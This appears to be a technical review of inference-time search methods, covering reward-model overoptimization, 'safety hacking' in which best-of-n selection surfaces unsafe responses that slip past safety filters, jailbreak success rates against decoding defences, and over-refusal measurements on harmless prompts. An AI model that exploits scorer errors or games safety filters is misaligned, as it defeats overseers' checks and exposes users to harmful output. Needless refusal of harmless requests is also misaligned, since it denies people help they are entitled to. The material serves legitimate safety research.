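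In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model (the gold model) as a stand-in for human judgment and trained other reward models (the proxies) on its preferences. As they searched harder against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Many later studies copy this design because a gold model can grade far more responses than people can. The design's weakness is that the gold model also makes mistakes, some of which the proxies may learn.

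The same pattern appears when developers train a model against a proxy instead of using the proxy to guide search. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score rose to 72%.

### Scorer error and coverage

Huang and colleagues worked out how much damage best-of-n can do with a scorer of given accuracy. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, and let C be the coverage ratio for a better policy, meaning how many times more probable that policy makes its own responses, on average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-n from the better policy is at most about

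$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the scorer's errors are concentrated on the rare responses that best-of-n favours, the mean squared error on the returned response can be n times the usual ε².

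As a rough illustration, if C = 16 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore constants and the logarithm, the sum is 0.39 at n = 50, falls to a minimum of 0.22 at about n = 217, and rises to 0.71 at n = 5,000. Huang and colleagues prove that this growth does occur in the worst case. For any n above a small minimum, some combination of scorer and true reward makes best-of-n do about that badly. They also prove that no method limited to sampling and scoring can guarantee a shortfall much below √C × ε, which is 0.04 here.

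These are worst cases, and safety is a fairly favourable case. With a simple safe/unsafe standard, the better policy makes every safe response more probable by the same factor. Best-of-n then comes close to the best possible guarantee if n is about C log(1/ε). In the example, this means 74 draws for a shortfall of roughly 0.1. Drawing far more than that still adds risk.

### Pessimistic sampling

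Best-of-n has only one setting, so drawing more responses also means trusting the scorer more. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Give each response the weight max(0, (s − λ)/β), where s is its score, and choose λ so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of draws, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

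The weight is the factor by which the method changes a response's probability. It rises linearly with the score, so for scores between 0 and 1 it can't exceed 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, however many responses the program draws. The exponential rule behind q* allows a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at the same β. The method is pessimistic because it treats a rare response with an outstanding score as a probable scoring error.

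For a fixed β, the worst-case guarantee no longer weakens as n grows. Actual performance can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested this on maths and science questions with a small Phi-3 model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model, using up to 8,192 responses per question:

| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-n | GSM8K: pessimistic | MATH: best-of-n | MATH: pessimistic |
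|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the only clear difference is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n did worse than no search. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers reported its best β but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With a good scorer or a moderate n, pessimism may help little.

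### Hedging with labelled examples

A developer with some trustworthy labels can measure where search stops helping. Let Q(v) be the average true quality of responses whose score puts them at rank v, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Since best-of-n multiplies the probability of rank v by nvⁿ⁻¹, the average quality of what it returns is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(v)\, n v^{n-1}\, dv$$

Suppose quality equals v up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it, because the scorer mistakenly gives its top 5% of scores to worthless responses. V(n) is then 0.45 for a single draw, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4, and falls to 0.39 for n = 16 and 0.04 for n = 64. This scorer would still do well on an ordinary accuracy test, because it ranks most pairs of responses correctly.

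Khalaf and colleagues use this relationship to choose how strongly to search, which they call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and finds the setting where V stops rising. It can tune n in best-of-n, the temperature in soft best-of-n, or their own variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra ones and returns the best. Best-of-Poisson has only one parameter to tune, and if the scores are evenly spread, it comes within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the ideal exponential distribution.

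One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the relationship between score and quality reversed for the top 5%. Soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. A second test repeated the gold-and-proxy design using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with deliberate errors in some of the training labels. With some proxies, true reward showed the familiar rise and fall as search increased, and tuning found the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was no search.

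Their theorem is too broad. It says that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once, whatever the true reward looks like. Suppose responses are good only if the scorer ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th. Best-of-3 then returns a good response 61% of the time, best-of-45 only 5%, and best-of-2,500 about 70%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a more careful version, that V can't have more turning points than Q. If Q has one peak, a developer can stop at the first n where V falls. Otherwise, stopping there might miss a later improvement, though reaching it would probably take too many samples to be worthwhile.

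### The top of the ranking

Averages over all responses miss the part of the ranking that search uses. At n = 64, nearly half of the responses that best-of-n returns come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues examine what happens there when the score is true quality plus a random error, which is independent of quality in the first three rows but not in the last:

| Error distribution | What best-of-n approaches as n grows |
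|---|---|
| Normal | The best possible quality |
| Laplace (moderately heavy tails) | A plateau above the base policy's average |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | The base policy's average |
| Normal, but most variable for bad responses | Possibly below the base policy's average |

When a scorer's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is more likely to come from a good response. When the errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error and is weak evidence of quality. In the last row, bad responses get the most erratic scores and so take most of the top places. One simulated scorer of this kind ordered 83% of pairs correctly and still failed. Safety scorers could plausibly have this problem, since a jailbroken response may be unlike anything in their training data.

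Gui and colleagues found few failures on real data. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. For one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. For three others, any search lowered accuracy, by 8 to 17 points at n = 32.

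They also tested whether the top of the ranking can guide a limit on n. They measured the top of the ranking on half of the prompts, capped n wherever it looked bad, and checked the result on the other half. Across the six bad combinations, the caps raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. Soft best-of-n gained the same amount, and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would fail about as well as the new measure did. The new measure has the advantage of relating directly to a particular n. None of these tasks involved safety.

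### Safety hacking

In filter-then-rank, the filter lets through a few unsafe responses, and the reward model may then rank them above the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the system returns a response that passes the learned filter but is unsafe by the true standard.

Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe response. Best-of-n returns an unsafe response whenever it draws one of these, which happens about 15% of the time at n = 16, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. If the share is 0.1%, the figures are 1.6%, 10% and 39%. However small the filter's average error is, best-of-n will still find its mistakes if n is large enough. Safety at large n depends on whether safe or unsafe responses dominate at the highest rewards.

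Wachi and colleagues simulated a case in which 39% of responses are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the rest are rejected. When the reward model's errors are five times as variable for the unsafe responses that pass as for the safe ones, the share of unsafe picks rises from 2.3% with a single draw to 99.96% with n = 8,192 draws. But a large n isn't dangerous by itself. When the errors are equally variable, the unsafe share falls to zero by n = 32, because the safe responses are better and the reward model's scores reflect that.

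For the real test, they used their pool of 256 Qwen2.5 responses to each of 714 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the responses, and a reward model from the Beaver project ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark decided which responses were truly unsafe. Every unsafe pick has one of two causes: either no safe response passed the filter, or one did but an unsafe response outranked it. The researchers measured the two separately and then repeated the test with a different reward model, Skywork, on the same responses:

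| Cause of unsafe pick | n = 1 | n = 256, Beaver | n = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe response passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe response outranked a safe one | – | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding. Drawing more responses nearly eliminated the first cause, since a safe candidate was almost always available by n = 256. With Beaver, bad ranking more than cancelled that gain. Only the reward model changed between the last two columns, so it must account for the difference. GPT-5 mini, which graded responses for safety and usefulness together, also scored Beaver's picks lower as n grew.

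The difference probably comes from what the reward models learned to score. The Beaver project trained separate models for helpfulness and harm, and a model that scores only helpfulness may score a response higher for complying with a harmful request. Keeping the two scores separate prevents high helpfulness from offsetting harm at the filter, but the ranking then doesn't penalize harmful responses that the filter misses. A ranking model that also penalizes harm seems the better choice, even behind a filter.

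These percentages exclude requests where the system abstained. This exclusion matters more in a third test, which used ShieldGemma-2B as the filter and Beaver as the reward model. Unsafe picks rose from 12.1% to 14.8% of answered requests, while abstentions fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. As a share of all requests, unsafe picks therefore rose from about 10% to 15%. The HarmBench classifier may also have mislabeled some of these responses as unsafe, particularly since it disagreed with the filter on all of them.

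### Why regularization can make ranking less safe

Wachi and colleagues also applied pessimistic sampling to the responses that pass the filter. In the 1% example, suppose every safe response scores 0.8, every unsafe one scores 1, and all of them pass. With β = 0.1, pessimistic sampling returns an unsafe response about 3% of the time, however large n is, whereas best-of-500 returns one 99% of the time.

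With Skywork, however, the regularized method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time at n = 256, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-scoring response. Some responses that passed the filter were unsafe, but Skywork usually scored safe responses higher, so taking the top score removed many of the unsafe ones. Regularization keeps the output close to a random choice among the responses that passed, so it weakens the scorer's effect whether that effect is helpful, as it was here, or harmful.

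The theory allows for this. If a fraction κ of the passing responses is unsafe, and C is now the coverage ratio measured against the passing responses, the chance of returning an unsafe one satisfies

$$\left|P(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\right| \le \sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}$$

A method that stays close to the filtered distribution can add only a little harm and remove only a little. Pessimism protects against a bad ranking model, but a developer who has checked that the model favours safe responses at the top of its ranking may do better without pessimism, at least for values of n within the range tested.

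### Does stepwise search exploit scorers more?

Wachi and colleagues' theory assumes that complete responses are sampled independently, so it does not cover beam search or tree search. They suspect that these methods amplify a filter's errors more than independent sampling does, because each score influences what the model writes next, but they did not measure this.

For the same n, stepwise search optimizes the score harder than best-of-n over complete responses. Suppose a response has 16 blocks, and the scorer makes an independent error on each with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of four complete responses by these errors alone gains about 4 points of error. Choosing the best of four at every block gains about 16, for the same amount of generated text. If true quality also adds up block by block, its gain is four times as large too. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*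 proves a related result for rewards that add up in this way. As responses get longer, whole-response best-of-n needs exponentially more samples to achieve the same average gain per block. Stepwise search therefore reaches the point where errors dominate with much less computation, but quality may have improved just as much by then. A fair comparison would match the methods on score or KL divergence, not on n.

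Small errors in the scorer can also compound. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally likely tokens, *a*, *b* and *c*, where a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. Suppose the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, and otherwise correct. A token-level sampler then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 500 tokens, this adds about 12 extra *a*'s, a shift of just over one standard deviation. If the program used the same scorer only on finished responses, the error would affect only the final token. The shift is harmless in this example, but wouldn't be if *a* stood for slightly riskier wording.

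Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors in the value estimates don't compound from token to token if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's value equals the average of the values one token later. The scorer may still be wrong about which responses are good. For inconsistent estimates, they propose a random walk that sometimes deletes the latest token instead of adding one. With enough steps, the walk samples complete responses in the correct proportions even if the intermediate values are somewhat wrong. It still relies on the score of the finished response, so it can't correct a scorer that rates harmful answers as safe.

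Scorers can also be unreliable on unfamiliar prefixes. Reward models can misjudge text that breaks off mid-word, as *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes. Search can also lead the model into text it would rarely have written otherwise, where the scorer was trained on few examples. For this reason, the guarantee for adaptive search in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) requires the scorer to remain calibrated given everything the search has done so far.

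Most token-level methods consider only tokens that the base model already finds likely, and Mudgal and colleagues penalize divergence from the base policy at every token. These limits prevent sudden jumps into high-scoring nonsense but protect less against gradual drift through individually plausible words. Threshold filters are better protected because they accept any token that passes instead of seeking the highest score, and they tolerated noisy values well in tests.

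### What direct measurements exist

The closest experiment comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search guided by a value model with drawing independent solutions, counting a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. With one finished solution, beam search solved 7 to 23 percentage points more problems from the MATH dataset, depending on difficulty. With 32, it solved 3 to 24 points fewer, even though it had considered eight candidates for every solution it kept. The losses were larger still on problems harder than those in the value model's training data.

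In 77% to 89% of the search's failures, the value model had pruned every partial solution that could have led to the right answer. A safety search could lose its safe openings in the same way. The result shows that scorers prune badly, but it doesn't show that beam search returns worse answers than best-of-n, because the test gives independent sampling a perfect judge. Best-of-n would have to pick one solution with a fallible scorer.

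Other findings point in different directions:

- *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) did compare the two methods with a scorer making the final choice. Beam search did better with small budgets and on hard questions, and best-of-n did better with larger budgets and on easy ones.
- In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), beam search guided by a language model judge improved with a larger budget in every setting. The largest budget was only 20 continuations per step, so a decline could lie beyond it.
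- In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Controlled Decoding got worse quickly as the researchers increased the weight on a Skywork reward model. They blame the decoding method itself, and a poorly trained value function could have the same effect as exploitation.
- *SpecBench* (2026) studied coding agents that search over whole programs. Longer searches did not close the gap between passing the available tests and working in real use, and the worst cases often grew.

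The SAFFRON-1 experiment is the closest thing to a safety measurement. Its attack success rate kept falling as the beam widened from 1 to 64, which is mild evidence against serious exploitation of the scorer at those widths. However, the responses were very short, and the judge may have made the same mistakes as the scorer.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs best-of-n and stepwise search with the same base model and safety scorer, then has an independent judge compare outputs with equal scores. If the judge found more harm in the stepwise outputs, that would be direct evidence that stepwise search exploits the scorer more. For now, the theoretical concerns justify testing stepwise methods more carefully, but they don't establish that these methods are less safe.

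### Checks before deployment

The most useful precaution is a judge that played no part in the search. It should be from a different model family than the scorer and trained on different data. People should also check a sample of its verdicts on responses the search selected, because a judge that is accurate on ordinary responses may fail on the unusual ones that search finds.

The search's own scores can't replace this check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-n with n up to 405. Of the three, the standard model scored its selected outputs highest, but the gold model scored those outputs lowest.

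With an independent judge, a developer can plot score and harm against n without rerunning the search for each value. The developer generates one pool of K responses per prompt, such as 256, and ranks them by score. If the program draws n of them at random, the chance that the response ranked j from the bottom is the best is

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{n}$$

Weighting the judge's verdicts by these probabilities gives the harm rate for every n up to K. The judge doesn't have to read every response, since with n = 64 and K = 256, for example, the winner is one of the 16 highest-scoring responses more than 99% of the time. Reusing one set of responses this way works only for best-of-n. With a beam or token-level method, the developer has to rerun the search at each width or steering strength.

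For filter-then-rank, the plot should show the two causes of unsafe picks separately. If no safe response passed the filter, the remedy is more draws, a better base model or a stricter filter. If unsafe responses outranked safe ones, more draws may make things worse, and the ranking model needs replacing or restraining. The same pool can give an early warning. Suppose 0.1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and score above some threshold, while only 0.01% are safe and score above it. Wachi and colleagues' bound then implies that best-of-1,000 returns an unsafe response at least 57% of the time.

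If harm starts to rise at some n, the developer should cap n below that point and confirm the cap on prompts not used to choose it. It makes sense to set and check the cap separately for each kind of request, since Gui and colleagues found all of their failures at the top of the ranking in one task. A curve that is still improving at n = 256 does not reliably predict results at n = 1,000, because a pool of 256 may contain none of the rare responses that a larger search would find.

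Combining several scorers also helps if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* bounds the average error of the most overrated candidate by √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the combined scorer's error and n is the number of candidates. For one scorer with an error variance of 1 and 64 candidates, the bound is 2.9. Averaging four such scorers lowers it to 1.4 if their errors are independent, 2.3 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and only 2.8 if the correlation is 0.9. Reward models often learn from similar data, so high correlations are likely. This fits the finding in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

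Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this as prohibitive in practice and instead adapts ideas from curiosity-driven exploration to make best-of-n more cautious with a single reward model. A compromise that uses less compute is to run the extra scorers only on the few candidates that the first one ranks highest, since it is most likely to have overrated those.

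## Measuring harm reduction against loss of quality

A search can lower the rate of harmful answers by finding better ones, or by making every answer shorter, vaguer or more likely to be a refusal, so a useful comparison measures harm and quality together. Chittepu and colleagues ran the closest head-to-head test of whole-response and token-level search on safety, in which every method used the same scoring formula, reward minus λ times cost.

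### Setting the price of harm

λ is the price of harm in units of reward. Suppose one response has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. At λ = 0.4 they score 4.2 and 4.0, so the search returns the more harmful one. At λ = 0.6 they score 3.8 and 4.0, and it returns the harmless one. Developers often choose λ by trial and error. Chittepu and colleagues' method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), derives it from a limit τ on the average cost.

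The aim is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, while keeping the average cost at or below τ. For a fixed λ, the best policy is q* with the combined score. The right λ is the one that minimizes

$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, e^{(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y))/\beta}\right] + \lambda\tau$$

where r is the reward and c is the cost. The slope of g equals τ minus the average cost under q*. A higher λ never raises that cost, so the slope never falls as λ grows, and a binary search can find where it reaches zero:

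1. Draw 20 responses from the base policy to each of 2,000 prompts, and compute every reward and cost.
2. For a trial λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), rescale the weights for each prompt to sum to one, and average the costs.
3. If the average is above τ, raise λ. If it is below, lower λ. Repeat until λ settles.

If the average cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. The search is fast because it reuses the same responses for every trial value of λ. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data in about two minutes and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting values as a cautious λ.

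They tried several limits on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with best-of-20:

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost of the returned responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

Quality loss rises steeply at the lowest values of τ because the base policy produces few responses with very low costs. At τ = −5, the calibration has no solution because of the same coverage problem.

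The average cost stayed within every feasible limit, as the theory predicts for whole responses. The calibration computes the average cost of complete responses under q*, and best-of-n approximates q* by choosing among complete responses. A token-level decoder given the same λ adjusts one token at a time without averaging correctly over the possible endings, so it isn't guaranteed to keep the average cost of its finished responses within τ. For such a decoder, λ only sets a reasonable trade-off between reward and harm. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this approximation comes from the decoders, not from LARA.

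Even best-of-n matches q* only approximately. Chittepu and colleagues advise using an n at least as large as the number of calibration responses per prompt, but the choice of n would not matter if the match were exact. They also prove a very loose bound on the calibration error. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1, and β = 1, reducing the part of the bound that depends on responses per prompt to 0.1 would take about 240 million responses per prompt. The observed costs are much better evidence that 20 responses per prompt are enough.

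### Best-of-n against token-level steering

Chittepu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, which they first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the reward and cost models on human preferences from BeaverTails. Best-of-20 chose among whole responses, while ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, a version of Controlled Decoding, steered the choice among the 50 most likely tokens with weight w = 2. The comparison also included two training methods, Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning under a cost limit, and SafeDPO, a safety-oriented version of direct preference optimization.

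Two 7-billion-parameter models from the Beaver project, one for helpfulness and one for harm, graded the Llama responses to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts:

- Safe RLHF had the best tradeoff overall.
- Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 had the best tradeoff among the inference-time methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless.
- With λ = 0, best-of-20 returned much more harmful responses. With λ = 2, it lost helpfulness for little extra safety.
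- All three token-level methods were more harmless than the fine-tuned starting model but less helpful. CD-Q was the most harmless of them.

This is good evidence for best-of-n over these token-level methods as configured, but the configuration matters a lot. The token-level methods ran at only one strength, w = 2. At that strength, a one-point difference between two tokens' scores multiplies their relative probability by 7.4, and this can happen at every position, whereas the KL divergence of best-of-20 is at most 2.0 for the whole response. One would expect steering too hard to produce responses that are safer and less helpful than the starting model's, so a weaker setting might have given a better tradeoff.

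The methods also used different amounts of compute. If each scorer is as large as the base model, best-of-20 processes the equivalent of 60 responses: 20 to generate them, 20 for the reward model and 20 for the cost model. CD-Q processes the equivalent of only about three, because it scores every possible next token in one pass. A developer could use the difference to draw 20 responses with CD-Q and return the best, but the experiment did not include this combination.

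Chittepu and colleagues attribute CD-Q's lead over ARGS and PARGS to its value function. This explanation fits the theory, but Controlled Decoding lost to ARGS in all of Rashid and colleagues' tests. Both groups had to train their own value models, so the ranking may depend on how well they trained them.

### Why the two judges disagreed

GPT-4o-mini also rated the Llama responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Safe RLHF was again the best method, and CD-Q was again the strongest token-level method. But best-of-20 received almost the same ratings at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2, whereas its scores from the Beaver models differed greatly.

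Across all methods and values of λ, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the Beaver models. A tradeoff is harder to detect when a judge's ratings rise and fall together. If both ratings vary by the same amount and have correlation ρ, only (1 − ρ)/2 of their combined variation comes from one rising as the other falls. That is about 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 44% for the Beaver models.

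Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one general impression, and they recommend the Beaver models for measuring tradeoffs. Their conclusion is plausible, but a low correlation between the Beaver models' ratings doesn't show that those ratings are right. Someone who thinks a detailed answer to a dangerous request helps nobody would also give correlated ratings. The Beaver judges may also share mistakes with the scorers that guided the search, since those scorers learned from preferences in BeaverTails, a dataset from the same project.

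The change may have been small, which could explain why GPT-4o-mini detected little difference. Raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the cost model's average score only from −3.50 to −4.13.

A flat tradeoff curve from a general-purpose judge therefore does not prove that quality was preserved, and a steep one from models related to the scorer may exaggerate the loss of quality that users would notice. The problem extends beyond search to training methods. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also measures its tradeoffs with the Beaver reward and cost models, and adds GPT-5.1 to judge win rates. Human ratings of a few hundred responses would help show which kind of judge is more reliable.

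### Tests that rank the methods differently

Yuan and colleagues got the opposite ranking on AdvBench. Besides best-of-n, they ran ARGS and a beam search over chunks of several tokens, all guided by the same reward model. The first four columns show the percentage of responses that a separate classifier judged harmful. The last two show the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH):

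| Method | 1B base | 3B base | 8B base | 1B instruct | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0 | 50.8 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| Best-of-64 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 57.0 | 16.0 |
| ARGS | 26.0 | 22.5 | 8.3 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Chunk-level beam search | 24.8 | 23.7 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 37.0 | 0.5 |

With the weakest base model, ARGS and beam search produced far fewer harmful responses than best-of-64 did. Stepwise search can build a safe answer that a weak model would almost never produce by sampling a whole response at once. The advantage shrank as the base model improved. With the instruction-tuned model, ARGS produced one harmful response out of 520, and best-of-64 produced four.

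ARGS made outputs safer but greatly reduced accuracy in maths. Beam search did slightly better than no search on GSM8K but almost never solved a MATH problem. Best-of-64 also lost accuracy on MATH, so the reward model was probably a poor guide there, and accuracy fell further with methods that used it more often.

The choice of measure also affects which method ranks higher. For the 1B base model, ARGS produced fewer harmful responses than best-of-64, but its average reward was lower (−8.76 against −7.16), so ranking by reward alone would favor best-of-64. With the 8B base model, ARGS took 63 seconds per response and best-of-64 took 7. Best-of-128 took 11 seconds, and its harmful rate of 7.1% was lower than that of ARGS, so best-of-n does better on that model when the methods are compared at equal time.

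Response length can also give a method a misleading advantage. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), an earlier version of the InferenceGuard paper, tested ARGS with a weighted reward and cost on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The answers were safe but earned very low rewards because most were very short. That cost model adds up harm token by token, so stopping early is an easy way to stay within the budget. Giving ARGS the remaining budget, as InferenceGuard does, was ineffective because the budget does not affect a token-by-token search until it runs out, and then the search cannot go back.

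Best-of-n's results also depend on the attack type and compute. In Qiu and colleagues' tests with prefilling attacks, it beat the older tree searches at equal compute but lost to their own token-level beam search. Kang, Chen and Li (2026) report in *C-SafeGen* that their segment-level method beat both best-of-10 and SafeDecoding on prompts with optimized adversarial suffixes. The method writes one claim at a time, roughly a sentence, and rewrites any claim that a guard model flags. It took about 7 seconds per response, or under 5 with a cache, while best-of-10 took over 40. Generating the ten responses one after another would explain the longer time, but they can be generated in parallel.

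Kang and colleagues measure risk as the guard model's probability that a response is unsafe. The same model decides when to rewrite, so the method keeps rewriting until that probability is low enough. They report no measure of helpfulness or over-refusal. The bleach example is a counterexample to their claimed theorem that the rewriting reproduces the base policy restricted to safe responses, because rewriting only the flagged part leaves too many responses that begin with "Gently".

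Wachi and colleagues found that replacing the reward model that ranks the filtered responses changed the rankings, even within one kind of search. Quamar and colleagues reported a near tie between best-of-n and their segment-level rejection method, STARS, but the result depends on which answers are used for comparison. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, STARS beat ordinary samples in 67% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. Against answers from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, however, STARS won 53% and ordinary samples from the same small model won 66%. Beating ordinary samples therefore doesn't guarantee better answers in general.

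### Separating the effects of steering and selection

Some systems search at both levels, so removing one shows what it contributed. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) restores safety to models that have lost it through fine-tuning on medicine, finance or maths. A small safety-trained model helps choose the first six tokens of three responses. The main model then completes each response, and a language model judge picks the safest.

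Chawla and colleagues' system raised refusals of AdvBench requests from 17.5% to 94.4% on a Llama-3.1-8B base model. With only one opening and no judge, it refused harmful requests as often or slightly more often, but it also refused 6.4 percentage points more of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The token-level step thus produced the safety gain, and choosing among whole responses mainly reduced false refusals.

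Refusals on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0% with the full system. Starting every response with a fixed safe opening did almost as well as the full system for about half the compute. The full system refused 97.7% of AdvBench requests and 23.7% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 94.4% and 22.3% for the fixed opening. Any elaborate method that works mainly on the opening should have to beat this baseline.

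The results again depended on the type of attack. WildJailbreak prompts disguise harmful requests over several sentences, and the full system refused only 20% of them, up from 13%. The finance model's refusal rate on these prompts fell by 9.5 percentage points.

### Independent tests of decoding defences

Researchers who propose a defence have an interest in its success, so outside evaluations are valuable. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B within one agent framework. They attacked the Llama model with nine standard jailbreaks, using 50 harmful requests for each, and measured over-refusal and usefulness on the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The table shows some of the Llama results, where utility is the average of a judge's scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness.

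| Defence | ASR, nine attacks | Over-refusal | Utility | Seconds to write the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 4.3 |
| SafeDecoding | 17.6% | 6.4% | 75.2% | 5.4 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 6.5 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 75.3% | 3.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 49.7 |
| Paraphrase | 0.7% | 33.2% | 47.0% | 32.0 |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.5 |

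SafeProbing, which checks the model's internal signals of harmful content as it generates text, did best on this model. It blocked most attacks with no measurable loss on harmless prompts, though generating an answer took about 50% longer. Self-Reminder, which only adds safety instructions to the prompt, blocked nearly as many attacks but refused far more harmless requests. Prompt Guard had an attack success rate of zero because it refused every prompt, including harmless ones.

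SafeDecoding's results carried over poorly from one evaluation to another. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it stopped every DeepInception attack but refused most harmless XSTest prompts on two older models. Here it refused only 6.4%, but 44% of DeepInception attacks succeeded, about the same as without a defence. It worked better against AutoDAN, reducing the attack success rate from 76% to 28%.

Mia and colleagues also combined security, utility and efficiency into one score, and using no defence ranked among the top three options for both models. That ranking is based on XSTest's plain harmful requests, and each model already handled at least 96% of those safely. It is therefore little help in deciding what to do under attack, where a third of the attempts succeeded.

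The 16 defences include neither best-of-n nor reward-guided decoding. The evaluation is informative about methods like SafeDecoding, but the main comparison between whole-response and token-level search still relies on studies by people proposing their own methods.

### How far to trust harm judgments

Harm ratings can be as unreliable as helpfulness ratings. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated evaluators with human labels. Under the suffix attack GCG, people found little difference between Llama-2 (4.2% harmful) and Llama-3 (5.0%). The HarmBench classifier's rates of 4.4% and 1.9% made Llama-3 look safer, while the 3.5% and 7.7% from OpenAI's moderation model made it look more dangerous. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 harmful responses, mostly misinformation, and the moderation model flagged 34 harmless ones, nearly all refusals.

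Large differences are more likely than small ones to hold when the judge changes. All eight evaluators scored removing a model's internal refusal signal as far more damaging than GCG, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. Most gaps between competing search methods are much smaller.

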